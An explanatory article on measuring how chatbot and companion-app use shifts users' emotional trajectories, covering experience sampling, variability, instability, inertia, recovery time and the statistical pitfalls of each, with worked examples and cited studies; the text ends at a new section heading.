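# Measuring how conversational AI shifts users' emotional trajectories over time

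## What an emotional trajectory is and why an average can miss it

An emotional trajectory is the sequence of one person's feelings over time, whether from one message to the next or over a whole year. Psychologists record trajectories by repeatedly asking people during their daily lives how they feel at that moment. They use the answers to measure how widely the feelings swing, how long they last and how soon they settle after an upset. The same measures might help evaluate chatbots, which many people now turn to for comfort and company as well as for help with work. For comfort and company, some people use a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Others use a companion app such as Replika or Character.AI, a chatbot product that offers an ongoing social or emotional relationship.

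A chatbot that someone talks to every day could change how their feelings move over a bad week without changing how good they feel on average that week. The average matters a good deal and is easier to measure, but detecting this kind of change requires another measure.

### Affect, and how to sample it

Affect is how a person feels at a given moment, whether the feeling is a passing emotion or a longer mood. Psychologists describe it on two dimensions: valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is, and arousal, which is how activated or calm the person feels. Anger is unpleasant and high in arousal, gloom is unpleasant and low in arousal, and contentment is pleasant and low in arousal. The American psychologist James Russell published this two-dimensional model in 1980. It has become standard, although *Conscious experience and emotion* notes that some psychologists doubt that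 arousal is as basic as valence. A conversation that takes a user from furious to gloomy lowers their arousal but barely changes their valence, so a scale from unhappy to happy would register almost nothing.

Experience sampling, also called ecological momentary assessment, means asking people repeatedly in daily life how they feel at that moment. Typically, a phone prompts participants at unpredictable times to answer a short questionnaire. In *Measuring affect dynamics*, Pirla, Taquet and Quoidbach (2022) used data from a French-language app of this kind, whose users rated their current state on a slider from 0 (very unhappy) to 100 (very happy). They analysed 7,016 people who had each given at least 50 ratings. Other researchers use several items instead of one. In the sleep study *Nocturnal exposure to a preferred ambient scent does not affect dream emotionality*, participants rated themselves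 on three nine-point scales, from displeased to pleased, sad to glad, and depressed to happy, which together gave a valence score.

This extra effort is worthwhile because people asked at the end of the month how they have been will remember it selectively. As Pirla and colleagues recount, people who look back on an emotional episode give too much weight to its most intense moments and its last ones. Answers to general questions also shift with whatever is on the person's mind. For example, people who have just answered questions about politics rate their overall happiness lower. Someone who looks back on a month with a chatbot is presumably prone to both errors, and may be reporting mainly on the best conversation and the latest.

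### One user on four timescales

Feelings change on several timescales at once, and a chatbot may shift them in different directions on different timescales. Researchers can measure these changes from turn to turn within a conversation, from before to after a session, from day to day, or from month to month.

Dana, an invented user, usually reports about 60 on the 0–100 slider. Before she had a chatbot, a quarrel with a colleague would put her at 30 for the evening. She would settle it the next morning and be back at 60 by that evening. Her readings over four evenings were 30, 60, 60, 60.

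Now she takes the quarrel to the chatbot. For the first few turns she goes over what the colleague said and gets angrier, and her score falls to 20. Then the conversation calms her, and her score is 50 when she closes the app. She feels well enough not to approach the colleague the next day, so the quarrel continues. Her four evening readings are 50, 50, 50 and 60.

Both sets of evenings average 52.5. Measured turn by turn, the start of the chat did harm. Measured across the whole session, Dana scored 20 points higher after the chat than before it. From day to day, an upset that used to pass by the following evening now takes three days to clear. Over months, there may be no visible change, or Dana's usual level may slip from 60 to 57 as she loses the habit of sorting things out with people. That drop would be too small to notice in any one week.

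Existing studies tend to cover one of these timescales. Quan (2026), in *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, gave 19 people an emotion-regulation companion for 14 days and collected self-reports before and after its guidance across 1,093 sessions. These reports measure change within a session, so they would catch Dana's 20 points. At about four sessions per person per day, they would also be frequent enough to show something about days, except that participants checked in when something had happened, so their quiet hours are missing. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for twelve months, long enough to catch a slow drift, but its measurements were much too far apart to show how anyone got over a quarrel.

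The same pattern can also mean different things at different timescales. *Emotional Inertia is Associated with Lower Well-Being* raises the possibility that large swings over hours or days are a sign of poorly regulated emotion, while swings over seconds or minutes are a healthy response to events. If so, emotional swings within a single conversation are not a warning sign, and researchers should not use the trajectory of one conversation as a stand-in for the trajectory over a month.

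### Four words for how feelings move

Dana's two runs of evenings differ in ways that have names.

Variability is how widely a person's affect spreads around their own average. Hers shrank because she no longer has an evening at 30. Instability is how large the changes are from one reading to the next. Hers also shrank, with the biggest change falling from 30 points to 10. Inertia is how strongly one reading predicts the next. Four readings are far too few to estimate it, but if every upset followed the new pattern, one lowish evening would come to predict another, and her inertia would rise. Recovery time is how long affect takes to return to its usual level after an event displaces it. Hers went from one day to three.

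Shuffling a month of readings would leave the average and the variability unchanged, because neither depends on the order of the readings. It would generally change instability and inertia, and recovery would lose its meaning. The formulas are in the next section.

It is unclear whether Dana is better off. Researchers have linked high variability and high instability to poorer well-being and several psychiatric disorders, so the chatbot seems to have helped her on those two measures. But they have also linked high inertia to low self-esteem and rumination, and the chatbot seems to have harmed her on inertia and recovery. An evaluator who reported only one of the four measures could conclude that the chatbot helped her or that it harmed her, depending on the measure. Researchers also still dispute how much information several of these measures add to the average, as Pirla and colleagues acknowledge.

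Researchers have studied some of the four more than others. *Contribution of Emotion Dynamics to Adolescent Psychosocial Well-Being* lists the average, variability, instability and inertia as the most studied quantities so far, but not recovery time. Researchers often infer recovery time from inertia instead, reasoning that feelings that carry over strongly from one reading to the next must be slow to fade. *Associations Between Daily EMA of Emotional Exhaustion and Monthly Burnout Symptoms* adopts this reasoning.

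### Comparing a person with others, or with themselves

Suppose a survey finds that the heaviest users of a companion app are the unhappiest. That is a between-person comparison, because it compares different people. A within-person comparison looks at one person's mood on evenings with the chatbot and on evenings without it. The two comparisons can give opposite results and both be correct.

*Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) describes a well-established example from cognitive psychology. People who answer test questions quickly also tend to answer them accurately, but any one person makes more mistakes when they speed up. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship across a whole population reverses within the groups or individuals that make it up.

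The same reversal can occur with a chatbot. Suppose one user's mood is 70 on evenings without the app and 75 on evenings with it, and they open it one evening in five. Another user's mood is 40 without it and 45 with it, and they open it four evenings in five. Both feel 5 points better on chatbot evenings. But the light user averages 71 and the heavy user 44, so in a survey of the two, heavy use would be associated with a mood 27 points lower. The heavy user was unhappier to begin with, which is probably why they use the chatbot so much.

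In August 2026, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reported in *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* that people with few social ties who seek emotional support from AI companions have lower well-being. This finding compares different people, so it could arise whether the companions harmed these users or helped every one of them a little.

The usual remedy is to split each measurement of the suspected cause into the person's own average, which captures differences between people, and the deviation from that average at that time, which captures changes within a person. Curran (2010), in *Hunting the Elusive Within-person and Between-person Effects in Random Coefficients Growth Models*, tested this method on simulated data about anxiety and drinking, with 500 people and nine measurements each. He set the between-person effect to +1.5 (anxious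 people drink more) and the within-person effect to −1.0 (people drink less in weeks when they are more anxious than usual, because they stay at home). The method recovered both almost exactly, at 1.51 and −0.99.

Then he let anxiety drift over the course of the study, and the same procedure gave a between-person effect of 0.71 and a within-person effect of −0.24. Removing each person's own trend first recovered most of the within-person effect, at −0.95, and raised the between-person effect to 1.25. Chatbot use seems very likely to drift too, as the novelty wears off for some people and others form a habit, so an analyst who doesn't remove these trends could miss most of a real effect.

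Even a clean within-person difference does not show what caused it, since Dana may open the app on evenings when she was going to feel better anyway. Measures of movement such as inertia are each calculated from a single person's readings, but much of the evidence that high inertia is a bad sign comes from comparing people who have a lot of it with people who have little. To evaluate a chatbot, we need to know whether the same person's inertia changes with use, and whether that change is bad for them. Comparisons between people do not guarantee an answer to either question, because a pattern across people carries over to individuals only when the data are ergodic, meaning roughly that people differ from one another in the same way that each of them varies over time. Kievit and colleagues think few data sets meet that condition.

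### What chatbot studies usually measure

Studies of chatbots mostly report outcomes other than momentary affect. The best-known example is a four-week randomised trial of ChatGPT with 981 participants, by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) covers the trial and an analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use. It defines emotional well-being as four outcomes, none of which is a feeling at a given moment: loneliness, socialisation, emotional dependence and problematic use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) prints the full questionnaires, which the first four rows below summarise. The last two rows describe widely used scales for depressive symptoms and life satisfaction.

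| Outcome | What the questionnaire asks | Answer scale |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | How often the person lacks companionship or feels left out or isolated | 1 (never) to 4 (often) |
| Socialisation | How many relatives and friends the person has heard from lately, can confide in and could call on for help | 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more) |
| Emotional dependence | Whether the person always needs the chatbot to be available and could bear to lose it | 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) |
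| Problematic use | Whether chatbot use costs the person sleep, tasks or other interests, and whether they have failed to cut down | 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree) |
| Depressive symptoms | How often in the past week the person felt depressed, had crying spells and so on | 0 (rarely or never) to 3 (most or all of the time) |
| Life satisfaction | Whether the person's life is, for example, close to their ideal | 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) |

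Questionnaires can detect changes that mood sampling would miss. For example, someone could enjoy every session with a companion app while becoming more dependent on it. But the questionnaires require people to judge a period of their life, or the chatbot itself, and researchers give them at long intervals. Fang and colleagues collected their four outcomes weekly, which yields only a handful of points per person. That is enough to estimate a trend, but too few to measure inertia or recovery.

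The same participants also rated their emotional state before and after each day's session. Over 28 days, this gives up to 56 ratings per person, enough for a rough trajectory, but no ratings were taken at other times of day. The trial's main analyses used the weekly scores.

### From the 1970s to the chatbot

Psychologists ran the first experience-sampling studies in the 1970s, and mobile phones later made the method routine. In 2022, Pirla and colleagues reported that, over the preceding decade, researchers had introduced dozens of new measures of how affect changes over time.

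In *Understanding Opportunities and Risks of Synthetic Relationships*, a December 2024 position paper for a chatbot workshop, Ventura and Köbis made an early proposal, though perhaps not the first, to study relationships with AI through experience sampling. They objected that most research had observed people in single encounters with an AI, where participants can often guess what the experimenter hopes to see and slow effects have no time to appear. Studies of people who already use a commercial app last longer, but those users chose the app themselves, and outside researchers cannot control how it behaves.

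Ventura and Köbis wanted researchers to run their own chatbots, prompt participants through the day about their emotional responses, thoughts and behaviour, and collect usage logs. They noted that an adaptive chatbot and its user adjust to each other, and both may be responding to something else in the user's life, so it is hard to tell which is influencing the other. They proposed letting the chatbot adapt only at set times, on a schedule that differs at random between groups of participants, and then comparing the groups.

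Much of that design would suit a study of emotional trajectories very well. Ventura and Köbis intended it mainly for studying whether people hand over their decisions to an AI and whether they come to prefer its company to that of humans. They proposed tracking trust, engagement and dependency over time, and did not mention inertia, instability or recovery.

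## Variability, instability and inertia, with a worked example

Suppose two chatbot users each rate how they feel every evening for ten days, on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good).

Series A: 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8

Series B: 5, 8, 2, 7, 3, 8, 2, 5, 4, 6

User A is steadily getting better, while user B is up one evening and down the next. Both series contain the same ten ratings in a different order, so both average 5.

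### The three formulas

Variability is the within-person standard deviation. With N ratings x(1), x(2) and so on, and a mean of M, the formula is:

SD = √[ Σ(x(t) − M)² / (N − 1) ]

The squared distances from the mean add up to 46 in both series, so the variance is 46/9, or 5.11, and the standard deviation is 2.26.

Instability is the mean squared successive difference (MSSD), which averages the squared changes from each rating to the next:

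MSSD = Σ(x(t) − x(t−1))² / (N − 1)

*Cognitive and affective trait and state factors influencing the long-term symptom course* credits this formula to the mathematician John von Neumann and his colleagues. Series A never moves by more than one point at a time, and its MSSD is 6/9, or 0.67. Series B moves by as much as six points, and its MSSD is 161/9, or 17.9. Some researchers take the square root to express the result in scale points, which gives a typical change of about 0.8 points for A and 4.2 for B.

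Inertia is the coefficient φ in a first-order autoregressive model, or AR(1), which predicts each rating from the one before:

x(t) = μ + φ(x(t−1) − μ) + error

Here μ is the person's usual level, and the error is the part of a rating that the previous rating does not predict, such as the effect of a quarrel or a good meal. If μ is 5 and φ is 0.5, we expect a rating of 3 tonight to be followed by a 4 tomorrow, because half of the deviation carries over. If φ is 0, tonight's rating does not help predict tomorrow's. If φ is negative, we expect a worse-than-usual evening to be followed by a better-than-usual one the next evening.

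*A comparative simulation study of AR(1) estimators in short time series* (Krone, Albers and Timmerman, 2015) compares six ways to estimate φ. The oldest is the lag-1 autocorrelation, which multiplies each deviation from the mean by the next deviation, adds up the products and divides the total by the sum of squared deviations. This gives 34/46, or 0.74, for A and −35/46, or −0.76, for B.

### Why the measures overlap

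The three measures are tied together by a short piece of algebra. The average squared difference between two quantities with the same mean is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. If a person's ratings have no trend, x(t) and x(t−1) have the same mean and the same variance, σ². In the AR(1) model their covariance is φσ². So:

MSSD = σ² + σ² − 2φσ² = 2σ²(1 − φ)

Any two of the three measures determine the third. If variability stays the same, higher inertia means lower instability. So if an evaluator reports that a chatbot left variability unchanged, raised inertia and lowered instability, the last two findings describe the same change.

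The formula works well for B, where it gives 18.0 against an actual 17.9, but for A it gives 2.67, four times the actual 0.67. In a finite series, the exact formula also subtracts the sum of the squared distances of the first and last ratings from the mean, divided by N − 1. This correction is usually trivial, and for B it is 0.1. For A it is 2.0, because A starts at the bottom of its range and ends at the top. The derivation assumes stationarity, meaning that the mean and variance don't change over time, and A doesn't meet that condition.

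Variability also depends partly on inertia. *Skewness and Staging* (Haqiqatkhah, Ryan and Hamaker, 2023) gives the variance of an AR(1) series as the variance of the errors divided by 1 − φ². If the error variance stays the same and φ rises from 0 to 0.5, the variance of the series goes up by a third and the MSSD goes down by a third. A chatbot that only made feelings carry over for longer would therefore shift all three measures, and someone looking at the standard deviation alone might conclude that users' lives had become more eventful.

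Dejonckheere, Mestdagh and colleagues combined 15 studies with 1,777 participants in *Complex affect dynamic measures add limited information*. People's averages and standard deviations together accounted for at least 78% of the differences between them in MSSD, but no more than 8% of the differences in inertia. Instability, as usually computed, therefore mostly duplicates variability, while inertia is more distinct. A later section covers whether inertia helps to predict well-being.

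### Steady improvement can pass for inertia

A φ of 0.74 is high. *Time series analysis for psychological research* cites a review of 248 sets of repeated behavioural measurements in which 80% of the autocorrelations fell between 0.1 and 0.49. The first user went from 2 to 8 in ten days, but an analyst who saw only φ might describe them as emotionally stuck.

The autocorrelation is high because of the trend. Early ratings are all below the mean of 5 and late ones are all above it, so neighbouring ratings fall on the same side whether or not one evening's mood influences the next. To separate the trend from any such influence, we fit a straight line to the ratings and analyse what is left over. The best-fitting line for A rises by 0.74 points a day (its match with the autocorrelation is a coincidence) and accounts for 98% of the variance.

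| Series | Standard deviation | MSSD | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.26 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| A, trend removed | 0.32 | 0.23 | −0.26 |
| B | 2.26 | 17.9 | −0.76 |

The apparent inertia is gone, but the −0.26 shouldn't be treated as a finding in itself. Every rating is within half a point of the line, so the residuals largely reflect rounding to whole numbers, and with ten ratings the standard error is about 0.3.

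This is a serious problem for evaluating chatbots, because a chatbot that helps people should produce a trend. Unless the analyst models that trend, users who steadily improve or steadily get worse will both appear to develop high inertia, which researchers usually take as a bad sign. The analyst also has to report the trend as a result, since removing it from the data removes the improvement.

Removing a straight-line trend is not always appropriate. If someone improves quickly and then levels off, the line will fit badly and the leftover curve will again look like inertia. A ten-day window is also too short to tell a lasting improvement from the upward half of a slow mood swing.

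### Readings at unequal intervals

φ has no meaning without a time interval. If readings are an hour apart, feelings have had little time to change and φ will be high; if they are a day apart, the same person's φ will be lower. In the AR(1) model, a carry-over of φ across one unit of time becomes φ^Δ across Δ units. A φ of 0.5 over three hours is 0.25 over six hours and 0.79 over one hour.

Chatbot use produces unequal gaps between mood readings because people choose when to open the app. For example, a user who rates their mood at the start of every chat might chat every six hours at first and every hour a month later. If their φ over three hours stays at 0.5 and their moods vary as much as before, an analyst who takes the readings in order and ignores the time between them will see inertia rise from 0.25 to 0.79 and instability fall by nearly three-quarters. Both changes result only from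 how often the user reports their mood.

The effects of long and short gaps do not cancel out. *Discrete- vs. Continuous-Time Modeling of Unequally Spaced Experience Sampling Method Data* (de Haan-Rietdijk, Voelkle and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a φ of 0.1 over 90 minutes, which becomes 0.32 over 45 minutes and 0.03 over 135 minutes. Although these two gaps average 90 minutes, their carry-overs average 0.18, nearly double the correct value of 0.1. The distortion is much smaller when φ is 0.4 or more.

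Continuous-time models deal with this by describing how affect moves at every instant, including the instants when nobody is measuring it. The simplest is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the continuous counterpart of AR(1):

rate of change of x = B(x − μ) + random noise

B is a negative number that sets how strongly affect is pulled back towards the usual level μ. The carry-over across any gap Δ is e^(BΔ). With B at −0.23 per hour, this gives the 0.79, 0.5 and 0.25 in the example above, so the same B describes the person whatever the schedule of readings. Fitting the model gives each pair of consecutive readings its own φ, calculated from the time between them, and its own error variance, which grows with the gap. A reading taken two days after the last one should therefore be nearly independent of it. B also determines the half-life of an upset, which the next section explains.

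To see how much timing matters, de Haan-Rietdijk and colleagues simulated people who answered ten prompts a day at random times. When the true φ was below 0.3, a standard analysis that left out the nights but treated all daytime gaps as equal could misestimate φ by up to 60%. Rounding the times to the nearest 15 minutes worked almost as well as using exact times, so an evaluator needs timestamps, but not very precise ones. In real data from three adolescents, one person's φ was 0.19 in the standard analysis and 0.05 in the continuous-time one. With only about 50 readings per person, neither estimate was clearly different from zero.

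The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process cannot produce a negative φ, because e^(BΔ) is always positive. It therefore cannot reproduce series B, and its closest fit would show no carry-over at all. It also takes the timing of readings as given, so if people open the app because they are upset, exact timestamps will not correct for that.

*Implicit learning across varying temporal scales* uses a simpler fix for instability, dividing each change in mood by the elapsed time and then squaring the result. This overcorrects because, in an autoregressive process, squared changes grow much more slowly than the square of the time gap. For the user above, the expected adjusted value is about ten times higher with hourly readings than with six-hourly ones, and two chats a few minutes apart could dominate the overall measure.

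### What happens overnight

Even a regular schedule has a long gap every night, and researchers handle it in different ways. The analysis in *DTVEM-RE* (2026), which presents a method for estimating carry-over at several lags for each person, counts readings by their order, so three hours in the afternoon and twelve hours overnight both count as one step. This tends to lower φ, because the overnight pairs are only weakly related. Dejonckheere and colleagues instead dropped every pair that spanned a night. *Analyzing Ecological Momentary Assessment Data with State-Space Models* (2023) describes a third option, which is to fill the night with readings marked as missing or, equivalently, to use a continuous-time model. Either way, the analyst assumes that the daytime process continues while the person sleeps.

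Lücke, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *What happens at night?*, tested that assumption on 254 adults from the Bronx, who answered five prompts a day for up to three two-week periods. For negative affect, φ was 0.28 across the average daytime gap of 2.6 hours. If the same process had continued through the average overnight gap of 13.7 hours, the carry-over to the next morning would have been about 0.001, but it was 0.19. The researchers also considered whether the process might pause during sleep, but counting only the waking hours would have given a carry-over of only about 0.05.

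So bad evenings do carry over into the next morning, far more than the usual models predict. It is less clear that sleep is the reason. Random error in the ratings would lower the daytime φ and make the carry-over extrapolated to 13.7 hours too low. Lücke and colleagues also acknowledge in *What happens at night?* that affect may not follow an AR(1) process. If moods have a slow component that lasts for days, carry-over will fade more slowly than φ^Δ at any time of day.

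For chatbot studies, it is probably safest to estimate a separate overnight φ, as Lücke and colleagues did. Many people talk to a companion late in the evening, so dropping the overnight pairs would remove the data needed to tell whether the comfort lasts until morning.

### Ratings at the bottom of the scale

People in reasonable health report little negative affect most of the time. In a study of 204 adults that Haqiqatkhah and colleagues reanalysed, participants rated their distress once a day from 0 to 7, and almost two-thirds had ratings heavily bunched near zero, which is a floor effect. If every rating is the same, the variance is zero and φ is undefined. To avoid this problem, *Get Over It! A Multilevel Threshold Autoregressive Model for State-Dependent Affect Regulation* excluded anyone whose standard deviation was below 0.1 on a five-point scale.

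When ratings are near the bottom of the scale, a single event can determine the autocorrelation. Ten ratings that are all 0 except for one 4 in the middle have an autocorrelation of −0.12. If the distress lasts for one more reading, giving two 4s in a row, the autocorrelation rises to 0.35. Variability is also affected, because ratings can't vary much when their average is close to zero. A chatbot that lowered distress would therefore tend to lower variability and instability too, without otherwise making anyone's emotions steadier.

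The effect on inertia is harder to predict. In the distress data, people with higher average distress also had higher inertia, with a correlation of 0.55 or 0.64 depending on the model. Some researchers suspected that the floor effect had created this pattern. Haqiqatkhah and colleagues tested this by simulating people whose inertia was unrelated to their average. The model that assumed everyone's errors were equally large was biased towards a negative correlation, by as much as −0.34. The model that let the size of the errors differ between people had a smaller, mostly positive bias of up to 0.18, but in the worst case 26% of analyses wrongly found a positive link. Longer series reduced the bias. Adding more people did not reliably reduce it, and often made a false finding more likely because the biased estimate became more precise.

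### Short series make inertia look too low

Estimates of φ from short series are too low on average when the true φ is positive, because the person's usual level has to be estimated from the same few readings. If someone is in an unusually good mood for most of a fortnight, their average for that fortnight rises too, and the long good spell looks like small movements around a normal level.

Krone and colleagues give the approximate bias in the estimated lag-1 autocorrelation as −(1 + 4φ)/T, where φ is the true autocorrelation and T is the number of readings. If φ is 0.4, we should expect an estimate of about 0.21 from 14 daily readings and about 0.35 from 56. A study that compared a two-week baseline with eight weeks of chatbot use would therefore tend to find that inertia had risen by about 0.14, even if the chatbot had no effect. Using periods of equal length, or a control group measured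 on the same schedule, removes most of this problem. Krone and colleagues repeat a traditional recommendation of at least 50 readings per series.

To correct the bias, Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue (2020), in *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes*, simulated thousands of short series and worked out which true φ best matched each estimate. With 15 readings, their correction reduced the average bias from −0.080 to almost zero, but the estimates became more scattered and the typical error rose slightly, from 0.263 to 0.286. The correction is useful for the average of a group. For one user with 15 readings, an error of more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1 makes φ close to useless with or without the correction.

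### Pooling people to steady the estimates

A multilevel model estimates everyone's φ together. It gives each person i their own usual level μᵢ and their own φᵢ, and assumes that the φᵢ are normally distributed around a group average. Each person's estimated φᵢ falls between the value estimated from their readings alone and the group average, and the fewer readings they have, the closer it is to the group average.

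Figures from Lücke and colleagues show how strong this pull can be. The average φ for daytime negative affect in their group was 0.28, with a standard deviation between people of 0.157. Suppose a new user's own readings suggest a φ of 0.70. With 15 readings, the sampling variance is about 0.055 and the variance between people is 0.025, so the user's data get about 31% of the weight and the pooled estimate is 0.41. With 100 readings, the user's data get about 73% of the weight and the estimate is 0.59.

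Analysts now usually pool data across participants. *Emotional Inertia is Associated with Lower Well-Being* used a multilevel model with 21 ratings per participant, after the same team had calculated a separate autocorrelation for each participant from 11 ratings and considered the results potentially unreliable. Pooled models still need enough data. For models that treat affect as a hidden state behind the questionnaire answers, Sørensen (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Structural Equation Models via State Space Marginalization*, cites minimum recommendations that range from 50 people with 25 readings each to 100 people with 100 readings each. Pooled estimates also still have the short-series bias if the analyst simply subtracts each person's observed average before estimating φ.

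These models allow φ to depend on other things, which is their most useful feature for evaluating a chatbot. An analyst can let each person have one φ after evenings with the chatbot and another after evenings without it, then estimate the average difference across everyone. The estimate of that average can be fairly precise even when no individual's estimate is. Individual estimates are less trustworthy for unusual people. If a chatbot kept a small minority of users stuck in bad moods, the model would pull their estimates towards everyone else's, most strongly for those with the fewest readings.

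## Recovery time after an upset

In the AR(1) model, a bad mood shrinks by the same proportion from each reading to the next, so researchers can calculate how long an upset should last from an estimate of φ. They can also wait for a real upset and follow the person's mood until it returns to normal. This takes more data and more decisions, but it doesn't rely on the model being right.

### Working out a half-life from inertia

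The half-life is the time it takes for half of a displacement to disappear. After n readings a fraction φⁿ of the displacement remains, and setting φⁿ to 0.5 gives:

half-life = ln 0.5 / ln φ readings

If readings are 90 minutes apart and φ is 0.7, the half-life is 1.94 readings, or about 2.9 hours. If φ is 0.3, the half-life is 0.58 readings, or about 52 minutes. It is undefined if φ is zero or negative. In a continuous-time model, the half-life is ln 0.5 / B, so a B of −0.23 per hour gives a half-life of three hours.

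Small errors in φ produce large errors in the half-life. With 50 readings and a φ of 0.7, the standard error is about 0.1, so the true φ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, and the half-life anywhere from 1.5 hours to nearly 10.

The formula also assumes that small everyday changes in mood and large upsets fade at the same rate. Most of the readings used to estimate φ come from ordinary hours, so someone who recovers quickly from a dull afternoon but broods over an insult for two days would have a low φ. The resulting short half-life would understate how long the insult affects them.

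*Embedding Research on Emotion Duration in a Network Model* reports that more intense emotional episodes last longer. This is consistent with the assumption of a constant half-life, because a 40-point drop needs three half-lives to come within 5 points of normal and a 10-point drop needs only one. But the same review reports that negative episodes are longer in people who ruminate and shorter when people reappraise the situation (rethink what it means for them). The rate of recovery therefore probably depends on how someone responds to an upset, which may include talking to a chatbot.

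High inertia can also come from events. If a colleague is unpleasant all week, a person's mood may stay low because new upsets keep arriving, even if they recover quickly from each one. *Emotional Inertia is Associated with Lower Well-Being* controlled for this by showing 302 students the same ten film clips in the same order. Students with higher inertia of negative emotion still tended to have lower well-being, so differences in events cannot fully explain the link. However, film clips are much milder than a quarrel, and the task measured feelings only over minutes.

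### Following an actual upset

For *Measuring resilience prospectively as the speed of affect recovery in daily life*, Kuranova, Booij and colleagues (2020) prompted 157 young people from a Belgian twin study ten times a day for six days. At each prompt, participants reported how they felt and how pleasant or unpleasant the most important event since the last prompt had been. They reported about 16 unpleasant events each, mostly minor. Because they rated the events themselves, a person in a bad mood may have reported a larger number of unpleasant events.

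The definition of an upset can change the measured recovery time. In *Positive Affective Recovery in Daily Life as a Momentary Mechanism*, Ader, Schick and colleagues (2022) pooled eight similar studies of 811 people, who were patients with a mental disorder, people at risk of one, or controls. After an unpleasant event, positive affect returned to its earlier level by the next prompt in all three groups. After a stressful activity, such as a tiring task the person would rather not do, patients and people at risk took until the second prompt to recover. Ader and colleagues used only the first stressor of each day to avoid accumulated effects from earlier ones.

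Researchers must also choose a baseline. Kuranova and colleagues compared people with their own average, while Ader and colleagues used the reading just before the stressor. A single earlier reading is risky because someone who was unusually cheerful at that moment will seem not to have recovered even after returning to their normal mood. *Virtual-reality induced nostalgia* used neither baseline and treated a feeling as over once it had stopped falling. That rule would work poorly for Dana, whose scores on her evenings with the chatbot were 50, 50, 50 and 60. She would count as recovered on the first evening, when she was still 10 points below her usual level.

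Both mood studies counted a group as recovered once its difference from baseline was no longer statistically significant. Recovery time therefore depends on sample size, because larger studies can detect smaller differences and recovery will appear to take longer in them. In Ader and colleagues' results for the two kinds of stressor combined, controls recovered in about 90 minutes and the other groups in about 180. But at 90 minutes, positive affect was nearly the same in both patients (0.11 standard deviations below baseline) and controls (0.07 below). The difference in recovery between groups was not significant, and at 180 minutes controls were 0.09 below baseline, slightly further than at 90. For a chatbot study, a fixed band would be a better definition of recovery, such as two readings in a row within 5 points of the person's usual level.

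An analyst has to measure the initial drop in mood separately from the recovery. Someone who drops 40 points and regains 20 is as far below normal as someone who drops 20 and regains nothing, but only the first has begun to recover. *Investigating interpretation bias and stress responses as risk factors*, a laboratory stress study, defined the reaction as the lowest mood in the 30 minutes after the stressor and recovery as mood at 45 minutes. The researchers had planned to use changes from baseline, but these were correlated with the baseline, so they adjusted for it statistically. Mood at 45 minutes still depends on the size of the drop, so an analyst who wants the speed of recovery also needs to adjust for the low point or estimate how quickly the reaction decays.

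### When an upset outlasts the readings

Some people go to bed or stop answering before they recover. Leaving them out would tend to remove the slowest recoveries and make people look more resilient than they are. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the time until death or relapse, includes each person for as long as they were observed.

Suppose researchers follow ten people after an upset, taking readings every 90 minutes. At the first reading, four have recovered. Two of the other six then go to bed, and by the next reading two of the remaining four have recovered. The estimated share still upset after three hours is 6/10 × 2/4, or 30%. Averaging only the six observed recovery times would give two hours and ignore the four people who were still upset when last observed.

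Analysts usually compare two conditions by estimating the hazard, the chance that an ongoing upset will end in the next short interval. The method assumes that people who drop out would have recovered at the same rate as those who stayed. That may be false if some people stop answering because they have calmed down or are too upset to look at their phone.

### Tweets before and after "I feel bad"

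Prompts 90 minutes apart cannot show what happens in the first few minutes. Fan, Varamesh and colleagues used Twitter to study them in *Does putting your emotions into words make you feel better?* (2018; final version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2019). They picked out 109,943 plain statements of feeling, such as "I feel bad" or "I'm feeling great", from the tweets of 665,081 randomly chosen users. Psychologists call putting a feeling into words affect labelling, and laboratory studies suggest that it weakens the emotion.

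Fan and colleagues excluded these statements and scored the same users' other tweets from six hours before to six hours after. They used VADER, a program that gives each tweet a valence from −1 to +1 based on a list of rated words, and averaged the scores across users for each minute. Valence began to fall about an hour before a negative statement, reached its lowest point at the statement and returned to normal about nine minutes later. Around positive statements, it rose for 38 minutes and took 53 minutes to fade. Fan and colleagues reported half-lives of 5 minutes for negative emotion and 11 minutes for positive emotion.

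The 5-minute figure is not comparable with the half-lives above. The curve fitted to the nine minutes after a negative statement is almost a straight line, so 5 minutes is about half the time it took to return to normal. The dip was also tiny, from about 0.10 to 0.08, so the average tweet was still slightly positive at the lowest point.

It is hard to tell from Fan and colleagues' study how quickly people felt better, or whether saying they felt bad helped. People may say so when they are at their worst, in which case some improvement would follow anyway, and the study had no comparison group of people who felt equally bad but kept it to themselves. It also excluded anyone who made two such statements within 48 hours. This removed people who had not recovered, such as someone who tweeted that they felt awful and said so again two hours later. Tweets were the only measure of feeling, so the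 study is much better evidence of how quickly people's language returns to normal than of how quickly they feel better. One of the researchers nevertheless concluded, in *Measuring the effect of expressing your feelings on social media*, that expressing emotions is good for you.

Other analyses of online text have produced very different recovery speeds. In *The individual dynamics of affective expression on social media*, Pellert, Schweighofer and Garcia (2020) fitted an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck model to 16.9 million Facebook status updates, and their decay rate for valence implies a half-life of 99 seconds. They also estimated that posting an update immediately removes about 60% of the person's deviation from baseline. Random scoring error could produce much the same result, because an extreme score is often partly a fluke and the next tends to be closer to average. *Unveiling the dynamics of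 emotions in society* analysed emotions in online conversations day by day, and its average carry-over implies a half-life of about four and a half days. The 99 seconds may mostly reflect how soon people change the subject, while the four and a half days describe a whole population's conversation. I would not use either to estimate how long one person's upset lasts.

### Slow recovery as a warning of depression

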